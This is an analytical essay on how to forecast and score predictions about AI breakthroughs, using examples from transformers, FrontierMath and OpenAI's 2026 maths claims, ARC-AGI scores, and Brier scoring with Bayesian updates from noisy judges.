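Even a working idea may not look like a breakthrough when it appears. In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described the mechanism now called attention, which they presented as a better way to translate. Neural translation programs at the time converted a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. With attention, a program could refer back to the original sentence for each new word.

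Google built attention into a large translation system based on LSTMs in 2016. That year, four of its researchers showed that a small network could judge whether one sentence follows from another using attention alone, without an LSTM to read the words in order. In June 2017, a Google team applied the same principle to translation and called the result the transformer. According to *Wired*, one conference reviewer was very enthusiastic, one was positive and one thought the paper was OK. The organisers put it in a poster session, and the best paper prizes went to other work. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on the design in 2018, and ChatGPT followed in 2022.

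A forecaster in 2015 who asked what language models were missing would therefore have found much of the answer in print. Finding it took little more time, but recognising what it was good for took three years, and building something that impressed the public took another five. An estimate of waiting time has to cover all three stages, although people usually mean only the first when they talk about discovery.

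Some important papers were even rejected. A leading conference turned down the LSTM paper that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber submitted in 1995. In 2013, another conference rejected Tomas Mikolov's first paper on word2vec, a fast way of representing words as lists of numbers. A follow-up paper won an award for lasting influence ten years later. In 2014, Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean had their paper on distillation rejected. Companies now routinely use this method to train a small model to imitate a large one.

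People retell these stories because the papers turned out to matter, but conferences also reject thousands of papers that never prove important. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the selection of papers for the 2014 NeurIPS conference, did a fairer test. They followed the submissions for seven years and compared the reviewers' scores with later citations. Higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, but they found no correlation among the accepted ones. The reviewers could recognise poor work but could not tell which of the good papers would matter most, as they would need to do to spot a breakthrough early.

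### Solved problems look easier

Once people know the answer to a question, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it considerably more likely than other readers did, even when it was false. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they could not fully set that knowledge aside.

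Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also had students estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

These experiments were about likelihood, but hindsight bias probably distorts judgements of difficulty too. Suppose reasoning training took 1,000 researcher-years to find and continual learning will take another 1,000. If reasoning training now looks like 300 researcher-years of work, continual learning will seem more than three times as hard. Someone who compares the two will wrongly conclude that only the hard advances are left, and may expect continual learning too late. Another forecaster could assume that it will also take 300 researcher-years, and expect it too early.

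### The people who know most

A list of everything people have tried without success would be one of the best guides to a problem's difficulty. In AI, companies know much of what would be on this list and have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 long-standing mathematical problems it attempted. The company has not released data on the problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Comparing the successes with the failures could teach researchers a lot about what is difficult for AI, but only OpenAI can do that. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* complains that AI companies in general have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematical results.

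Later that month, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Proving this is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is satisfied that it is correct. Until then, nobody else can judge how hard the problem was or whether the model solved it, though withholding the proof may well be responsible.

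What insiders do reveal can go out of date quickly. When OpenAI announced Astra's first ten mathematical results, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On 8 September, OpenAI released what it said was a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the version OpenAI had checked by computer does not match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem.

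### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people and language models can predict research results, using pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. The people and models read detailed descriptions of both methods, with the results left out, and predicted which had won on more of the benchmarks in the original paper.

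Twenty-five language processing researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas. Five of them assessed each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what coin flips would give.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the best performer on each topic after the fact, and these people got 60% right. Topics had nine pairs on average, and the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would get about 69% right, so this result is not evidence that some experts had real foresight. The experts also didn't agree with each other much. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, while five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

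A trained language model did better. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585, each of which included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without this training, the leading models of the time did no better than chance. The trained model beat the experts by only seven pairs out of 45, so luck may explain much of the difference. The 77% is much more reliable because it comes from a far larger sample.

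Results like these must therefore be partly predictable, even though the experts could not predict them. One reason the experts failed may be that people were often misled when the more mathematically complicated idea was the worse one. Language models have also beaten human experts at predicting results outside AI. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that both the models and the neuroscientists were more likely to be right when they were confident.

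This would be hard to extend to breakthroughs. Wen's pairs of ideas were mostly modest variations on existing methods, and both ideas in a pair had already been written down, whereas someone forecasting AGI has to judge ideas that don't exist yet. GPT-4.1 also needed thousands of past outcomes to learn from, but only a handful of advances have been as large as the transformer.

### Rating open problems in advance

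Epoch AI ran a test closer to Hilbert's. In January 2026 it published 14 unsolved problems, described in its *FrontierMath*. It asked the mathematicians who contributed them to estimate, before any AI had solved each problem, how long the person best suited to it would need for an even chance of solving it. The shortest estimate was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, but the mathematicians warned that their guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise".

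They also placed each problem in one of four tiers: moderately interesting, solid result, major advance, or breakthrough. The tiers describe how much other mathematicians would care about a solution, so they measure something closer to the size of an advance than to its difficulty. A major advance, for instance, is a result that a typical researcher in a broad area such as number theory would take the time to understand.

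The three problems below have both a published advance judgement and a solution.

| Problem | Tier | Judgement in advance | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building large hypergraphs without a certain property | Moderately interesting | One to three months for an expert | GPT-5.4 Pro solved it |
| Describing the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | Solid result | A messy answer, but no major new concepts | Claude Fable 5 solved it in June |
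| Finding a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 | Major advance | Out of reach of known techniques | Huang and colleagues solved it by August, with help from AI |

The three problems were solved in the order of their tiers, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Epoch withdrew its example from the top tier, a question about knots, after finding that the program for checking answers was unreliable, so that problem can't be scored.

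The best advance judgement was on the Galois group problem. Mathematicians had already solved the corresponding problem for every odd prime number. In Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, the contributor expected the remaining case to be laborious but to need no major new concepts. He thought this made it a good target for AI, and he was right. He could foresee the approach because the solution was likely to resemble one he already knew.

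No such model existed for the M23 problem. Epoch wrote in January that the problem seemed to need a conceptual approach, and the leading AI systems showed little promise on any of the 14 problems. Seven months later, a group of mathematicians had solved the M23 problem with AI, and one of them said the human and AI contributions could not be clearly separated. Epoch also provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a large grid of plus and minus ones that mathematicians had long sought.

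The hypergraph problem shows how abruptly difficulty can change. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed all four of its attempts, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded once in four. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had wondered whether the successful approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. He called the solution exciting. In July, however, Epoch removed the problem from its list because "in hindsight" it was not notable enough, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath* (2026). Epoch had tried to avoid overrating problems by choosing the lower tier whenever it was unsure. The removal may have been a fair correction, but hindsight bias could also explain it, and no one can know whether Epoch would have removed the problem if it had remained unsolved.

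OpenAI's October results suggest that a problem's importance is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a count by which the solved problems include 90 of the 500 most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, its model solved 18% of them, compared with about 9% of all 4,000 problems. These figures are provisional because only 127 of the 372 solutions came with a computer-checked proof. AI solved a smaller share of the problems on a list that Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose partly for difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Astra had $300 of computing for each of 68 open problems and solved 3%, or about two. It also had to write its proofs in a form that a computer can check, which made the test harder.

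Experts on AI mathematics have not done much better at predicting the field as a whole. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Dan Romik, a mathematician who helped Epoch select its problems, forecast that AI would prove at least one dramatic result within a year, but that any breakthrough proofs in that time would be fairly short. The dramatic result seems to have arrived within months, but many of OpenAI's October papers run to more than 100 pages. Timothy Gowers did better in 2000, when he predicted that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). But a prediction that spans a century is easy to get right, and too broad to help anyone decide whether zero or two breakthroughs remain before AGI.

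Some problems may have stayed open mainly because nobody had asked a capable model to solve them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the ten problems Astra solved had seen no progress on their main questions for at least a decade. One was whether there are groups that finite groups can't approximate in a particular way. After OpenAI announced that such groups exist, people put the question to two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, and both found proofs in an ordinary chat window. The users now knew which answer to ask for, which may have helped. If it didn't, the earlier models could have solved the problem before Astra did, and the years it had stood open were a poor measure of how hard it was for AI.

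## How can these judgements be tested as the years pass?

Nobody can measure in advance how hard a missing idea will be to find, but forecasters can write down what they expect and check it later. Few people who argue about AI have done this clearly enough to be judged right or wrong. Yudkowsky's estimate of "zero to two more breakthroughs", for example, can't be scored.

Before others can score a forecast about breakthroughs, it needs:

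- an ability, described so that strangers would agree on whether a system has it
- a date
- a definition of a breakthrough, fixed before anyone knows the result
- judges with no stake in the verdict
- a probability
- a scoring rule

*2023 in AI predictions*, a collection by the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, includes a prediction that describes an ability well. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt imagined giving the mathematicians at the University of California, San Diego five theorems picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He put a 50% chance on a language model of 2030 proving more of them than the median mathematician, and faster. Because the theorems are picked at random, nobody can select ones that suit the model.

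The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives some of his predictions both a "no earlier than" date and a "by" date, so that they can be proved wrong if the event comes too early or too late. He tries to be precise about what he is predicting, but admits that this is almost impossible. Brooks (2023) explains in *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01* that he never edits his original 2018 post, even to fix typos, and only adds dated comments each year.

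Independent judges matter because people are generous when they grade themselves. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed several futurists' records, quotes the count behind this figure. Of 147 predictions, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. Two people whose bet appears in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* have instead left the verdict to the mathematician Daniel Litt. On 31 December 2030 he will decide whether AI has produced any interesting mathematical research, and the loser will pay $1,000. "Interesting" is vague, so it helps that they have agreed on who will interpret it.

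Forecasters most often leave out the definition of a breakthrough. They could count only techniques with a compute-equivalent gain of at least 100, or name a panel to vote on which techniques qualify. A gain depends on the scale at which it is measured, and a panel can be wrong, but either method would stop people from deciding what counts after they have seen the result.

### Scoring a probability

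The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let *p* be the probability someone gave to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

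Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Forecasters can't change *q*(1 − *q*), but they can reduce (*p* − *q*)² to zero by setting *p* equal to *q*.

The rule heavily penalizes overconfidence. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations for the rest of the century and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. About 45% came true, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. If Kahn and Wiener meant that each had a 90% chance, their average score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have given them a much better score of 0.25.

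The score on a single prediction is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong on about one in five predictions made with 80% confidence. Weather forecasters get a new result every day, but AI has had only a handful of large breakthroughs since 2012, so it would take decades to compare forecasters on those alone.

### Eight puzzles about coloured stones

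Taylor and Paul Christiano came close to a complete test in the comments under her 2023 collection. Taylor had been writing small puzzles that people find easy but GPT-4 often got wrong. In one, the solver must arrange coloured stones in a 3 × 3 grid so that exactly one row and exactly one column have a single colour, the other rows and columns have no repeats, and all four corners differ. She kept seven more puzzles offline so that companies couldn't train on them. She predicted that the best language model at the end of 2024 would probably not solve four of the eight.

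She also said in advance that if she was wrong, she would conclude that language models were advancing perhaps 1.6 times as fast as she had thought, at least in the short term. Christiano gave a 70% chance that a model would solve a puzzle of similar difficulty by the same date.

o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved seven of the eight. Christiano's forecast therefore scores 0.09. Taylor's can't be scored because "probably" isn't a number, but if she meant 60%, it would score 0.36.

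They had not agreed on what would count as a breakthrough. Christiano expected fine-tuning and better prompting to fix the failures, probably on GPT-4 itself, but the model that fixed them came from reasoning training. When Taylor later graded a similar prediction of hers as false, she wrote that she had underestimated progress "especially from reasoning models". Christiano was right about the cause as well as the date if reasoning training is a form of fine-tuning, but if it is a breakthrough, the puzzles may have needed one after all, which arrived within a year.

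### Seven abilities that supposedly need a breakthrough

Another commenter under the 2023 collection made the most direct predictions about breakthroughs. They listed seven things AI would not do without a breakthrough "substantially more significant than the invention of transformers", and gave their confidence in each prediction.

| Ability | Confidence | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
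| Inventing new things in science and technology, roughly as people do | 80% | Arguably reached in mathematics, no verdict possible |
| Routinely advising executives on strategy | 75% | Too vague to judge |
| Routinely advising politicians on strategy | 72% | Too vague to judge |
| Learning to drive from a human teacher in about as many lessons as a person | 67% | No known success |
| Winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on about as many problems as a contestant sees | 65% | Gold in 2025, but with far more training |
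| Superhuman play at the board game Diplomacy after about as many games as a person plays | 60% | No known success |
| Superhuman play at Go, with the same limit | 55% | No known success |

The first prediction looks the most doubtful. OpenAI's unreleased model has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, if the proofs are correct. But the commenter wrote "science and technology", which may not include mathematics, and nobody can say whether the model works "roughly the way humans do it". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did poorly on open-ended AI research. Even if everyone agreed that AI now has this ability, they couldn't tell whether it came from a breakthrough, because OpenAI hasn't revealed enough about the model.

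The predictions about executives and politicians depend on the difference between a "glorified search engine" and a "full-fledged advisor". In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. That is more than a search but less than most people expect of an adviser. The commenter didn't say how many politicians would have to do it before it counted as routine. Even with a clear threshold, these predictions would partly test trust and confidentiality rules, which can delay the use of a capable system for years.

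The driving prediction is more exact, because someone could count the lessons and the accidents. It still isn't clear whether a model that has read the highway code and watched thousands of hours of dashcam video has already had "additional driving training data". A bigger problem is that companies have plenty of recorded driving and little reason to try without it, and if nobody tries, a lack of success isn't evidence that the task is hard. Christiano raised the same objection when Taylor predicted that AI probably wouldn't finish *Ocarina of Time*, a Zelda video game, by 2033 with under 100 hours of practice at the series. A fair attempt seemed to require training a new model on data with everything about Zelda removed.

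Whether the olympiad prediction still holds also depends on the limit on training data. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, but neither company claimed to have used as few practice problems as a teenager does. The predictions about games depend on the same limit. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online Diplomacy league in 2022, but it had learned from tens of thousands of games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days. The limit is reasonable, since learning from little data is one of the main things language models may lack. But it means that no amount of progress can prove these predictions wrong if companies use as much data as they like.

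None of the seven predictions has a date, and after almost three years none has a Brier score. A prediction of this form fails only if the ability arrives before a large enough breakthrough does. It can't fail if the ability never arrives, or once the breakthrough has come.

The unit of comparison, the transformer's gain, is also uncertain. Estimates of it run from 7.2 to 352, so an advance worth a factor of 50 would be "substantially more significant" than the transformer by the lowest estimate and much less significant by the highest. The chances of failure implied by the commenter's confidences add up to 20 + 25 + 28 + 33 + 35 + 40 + 45 = 226%, so the commenter expected about two of the seven judgements to fail eventually, and one clear failure would not be enough to discredit the list.

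The olympiad prediction could become a proper test with a few changes. It might say that by the end of 2030 a model trained on at most 20,000 mathematical problems will win gold, with an outside auditor checking the data. Five named researchers would decide whether the model relied on a breakthrough, using a minimum gain that everyone had accepted beforehand. Forecasters would then divide 100% among three outcomes:

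- the model wins gold without a breakthrough
- the model wins gold with one
- no such model wins gold by the date

This gives everyone a score in 2030, including people who expect nothing to happen.

### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to handle ARC-AGI. In June 2024 he helped launch a prize for solving it, and the organisers said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that the field needed new ideas.

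| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Low single digits (reasoning models at release) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | About 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026), then 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

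Chollet was largely right on the first version. OpenAI made its models much larger between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but this raised the score only from 0 to about 5%. Reasoning training then raised it to 75.7%, though the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles. Using 172 times as much computing on the answers added only another 12 points. However, the idea was closer than "stalled" suggested, since OpenAI had a prototype reasoning model seven months before the prize began.

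The second version keeps the same format but has harder rules. Scores on it rose from almost nothing to 77.1% in eleven months, though no company announced a change in method comparable to reasoning training in that time. The most likely explanation is larger reinforcement learning runs, longer reasoning and more practice on similar puzzles. This supports the view that once researchers have found the key idea, they can make large gains with familiar methods.

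In an online argument, a commenter challenged sceptics to design a benchmark that AI could not master without some crucial innovation, and said that people keep trying but models master the results every year. Someone replied that such benchmarks suit language models because they consist of single questions with single answers. ARC-AGI-3 partly meets this objection, because the solver has to act, see what happens and discover the goal, but scores on it rose even faster.

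Whether a forecast proves right can depend on the test setup. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup but 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning, so a forecast that AI would reach 85% in 2026 is right only with the adapter. The 37-point difference came from better handling of the model's memory, which most people would call engineering, as they would the agent loop.

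The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup is much harder to explain. OpenAI hasn't described Astra's design, so outsiders can't separate the effects of scale, practice on similar games and new ideas.

Low starting scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people but hard for current models, so each new version is bound to start low. The speed at which scores then rise is better evidence. If a fourth version stayed near zero for three years while companies tried hard to beat it, that would be a much stronger sign that something is missing than any of the first three versions has been.

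### Newman's signs of a fast path

Newman's January 2025 essay, cross-posted as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, gives people outside the AI companies a checklist of signs to watch. If AGI was going to arrive within a few years, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The year isn't over, but there is already some evidence on most of the signs.

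| Sign of a fast path | Evidence by autumn 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving on very hard tests | Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath tier and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam | Mostly |
| AI handles work outside a chat window | Astra scored 72.6% at operating a computer and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Partly |
| AI carries out longer and longer tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 did a programming task estimated at 2 to 17 weeks of human work | Yes, where a program can check the result |
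| Larger models still bring broad gains | Astra followed OpenAI's largest training run | Probably |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing | The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year | Yes |
| AI becomes hard to trick | Newman set no measure | Unclear |
| Ordinary users adopt agents that adapt like a new employee | Newman set no measure | Unclear |
| At least one breakthrough a year on a par with reasoning training | None publicly confirmed since 2024 | Not visibly |

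The result on long tasks comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR. Opus 4.7 finished the job in 14 hours for $251, according to Clark (2026), though no model has yet solved the benchmark's hardest tasks. But Newman wanted agents that could also handle long tasks without clear right answers.

There is good reason to keep AI's results on automatically scored tasks apart from its results in real work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that AI may do better on work that a computer can score, partly because companies train it with automatic scoring. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take a person about an hour. But in METR's experiment with experienced programmers, AI tools slowed them down, even though many of their tasks were about that long.

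Anyone who says that AI hasn't improved at tasks without clear answers faces a similar problem. Julius Simonelli, who read a draft of Newman's essay, asked how Newman could know that o1 and o3 were no better at such tasks when performance on them is so hard to measure.

The last row is the most relevant to missing breakthroughs. Newman was looking especially for techniques that helped with continual learning, long tasks, or the use of outside knowledge such as notes and to-do lists. Models now use notes well, but this seems to have come from gradual improvement rather than a discovery. So AI has made much of the progress Newman expected from breakthroughs without any publicly known breakthrough. Either companies made one and kept it secret, or less depended on breakthroughs than he thought, and he had no row for determining which.

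### When a named gap stays open

A commenter on the debate about Yudkowsky's range proposed naming specific things that AI can't do and that a breakthrough might plausibly fix, such as continual learning. If nobody has produced any version of one of these abilities after two or three years, it might stop being an important candidate for the next breakthrough. If somebody does produce a promising version, ordinary improvement takes over.

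For example, suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the missing idea is easy, with a 50% chance of discovery each year, or hard, with a 5% chance. The overall chance of discovery in the first year is then 27.5%. An easy idea has a 12.5% chance of going undiscovered for three years, while a hard one has about an 86% chance. So if three years pass without success, the forecaster should be 87% sure that the idea is hard and put the chance of discovery in the following year at 11%.

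After three years of failure, continual learning is less likely to be the next gap to close, but it is no less important. If AGI requires it, those three years should push back the expected date of AGI. It would be a mistake to drop continual learning from a list of missing breakthroughs because it has gone unsolved for so long, and then conclude that fewer remain. The calculation also assumes that companies were trying to solve the problem. If they had no commercial reason to, the three years are weak evidence that it is hard.

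The deadlines for some predictions about specific candidate breakthroughs have already passed. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor lists a prediction that a small model able to learn continuously would match GPT-4 within six months, and marks it false. That is evidence against the optimism about one line of research, but only weak evidence against continual learning in general.

Other judgements concern the whole field. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, predicted that in 2035 nobody will see new trends beyond transformers, scaling, reasoning and models that handle more kinds of data. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predicted that large language models won't remain at the leading edge for more than a decade. By the mid-2030s it should be fairly clear who was closer, even without an agreed way to measure the size of a breakthrough, because a change in the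 basic design of leading systems is easy to notice.

### What forecasting records can show

Forecasts of benchmark scores have missed in both directions. In 2021, a group of forecasters with strong records predicted that the best model in June 2022 would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, but his forecasts a year later for 2023 scores were notably better.

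The researcher Ajeya Cotra registered forecasts for 2025 in December 2024 and later graded them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and far too pessimistic about how much money AI companies would earn. Most of the evaluated predictions about 2025 in Taylor's collection overestimated AI. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which earns a Brier score of 0.36. Another expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score Taylor cites is 37.2%. But Taylor warns that people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect impressive results from AI.

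The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its own panel, which should reduce this bias. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This pattern resembles the MATH forecasts more than Cotra's, and it is a reason to expect future scores to arrive earlier than the panel predicts. It doesn't show that the panel overestimates the number of missing breakthroughs.

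Suppose two forecasters both predict that a model will score 60% on some test next year. One expects scaling to be enough, while the other expects scaling to fall short and a new idea to make up the difference. If the model scores 60%, both predictions are correct, but we still don't know which forecaster was right about breakthroughs. A third forecaster, who predicted 30%, may understand the ideas involved better but have underestimated how much companies would spend.

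Benchmark forecasts test a theory better when the forecaster explains beforehand why the theory implies a particular score. One sceptic bet Daniel Kokotajlo that METR's time horizon would not reach eight hours by 2027. The sceptic expected progress to stall somewhere between 4 and 16 hours, because tasks of that length seemed to require a model to build up its own detailed understanding of a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in early 2026, and the sceptic conceded. He said he now thought AGI was more likely than not to come very soon, though not only because of the bet. He still believed parts of his account of language models had held up.

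Another sceptic in the discussion of the bet held a view that is harder to test. He argued that language models might complete long tasks by retrieving stored solutions, and that this might stop working for tasks that take a week, a month or more than a year, or might never stop working. In his view, even a horizon of more than a year might not mean that the models were becoming AGI. But he expected the limit to be under a month, which others can check. The MirrorCode result is already close to this limit, although one finished task does not establish a 50% success rate, and a program could check the answer.

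### How far one result should move anyone

Suppose two views of the remaining breakthroughs seem equally likely. On the "small" view, AI needs only modest ideas, and on the "large" view it needs something on the scale of the transformer. Before the test, supporters of both views agree that if a certain ability arrives, the chance of it arriving without a breakthrough is 0.8 on the small view and 0.2 on the large view. The ability then arrives, and everyone can see that it took no breakthrough.

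The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Even odds therefore become 4 to 1, and the probability of the small view rises from 50% to 80%.

In practice, the judges who decide whether there was a breakthrough can be wrong. Suppose they misclassify 30% of cases in each direction. On the small view, the chance that they report no breakthrough is 0.8 × 0.7 (there was none and they got it right) plus 0.2 × 0.3 (there was one and they missed it), which is 0.62. On the large view, it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The ratio falls to 0.62/0.38, so the odds for the small view are only about 1.6 to 1, or 62%.

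| Judges' errors | Odds for the small view after "no breakthrough" |
|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 |
| 10% in each direction | 2.8 to 1 |
| 30% in each direction | 1.6 to 1 |
| 50% in each direction | 1 to 1 |

Someone who began with a firm opinion would hardly change it. If a sceptic gave the small view a 10% chance of being right, a verdict that was certain to be correct would raise that to 31%, but a verdict from judges who are wrong 30% of the time would raise it only to 15%.

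Using more judges helps if their mistakes are independent. A majority of five, each wrong 30% of the time, is wrong about 16% of the time, which gives odds of about 2.4 to 1. Judging several abilities helps in the same way, and three verdicts at 1.6 to 1 combine to give slightly more than 4 to 1. But the mistakes probably won't be independent, because all the judges depend on what the same few companies publish.

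Secrecy also makes judges more likely to miss a real breakthrough than to report a false one. Suppose they never report a false one but miss 30% of real ones because companies hide them. A verdict of "no breakthrough" then gives odds of 0.86 to 0.44, or about 2 to 1, for the small view. A verdict of "breakthrough" gives the full 4 to 1 for the large view, because that verdict is always true. A published breakthrough is therefore stronger evidence than a year in which companies announce none.

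Companies could improve the verdicts considerably by publishing what happens to a model when they leave out one technique at a time. Gundlach and colleagues did this for small transformers. If similar experiments on leading models cut the judges' error rate from 30% to 10%, we would learn about as much from one result as we now learn from two.
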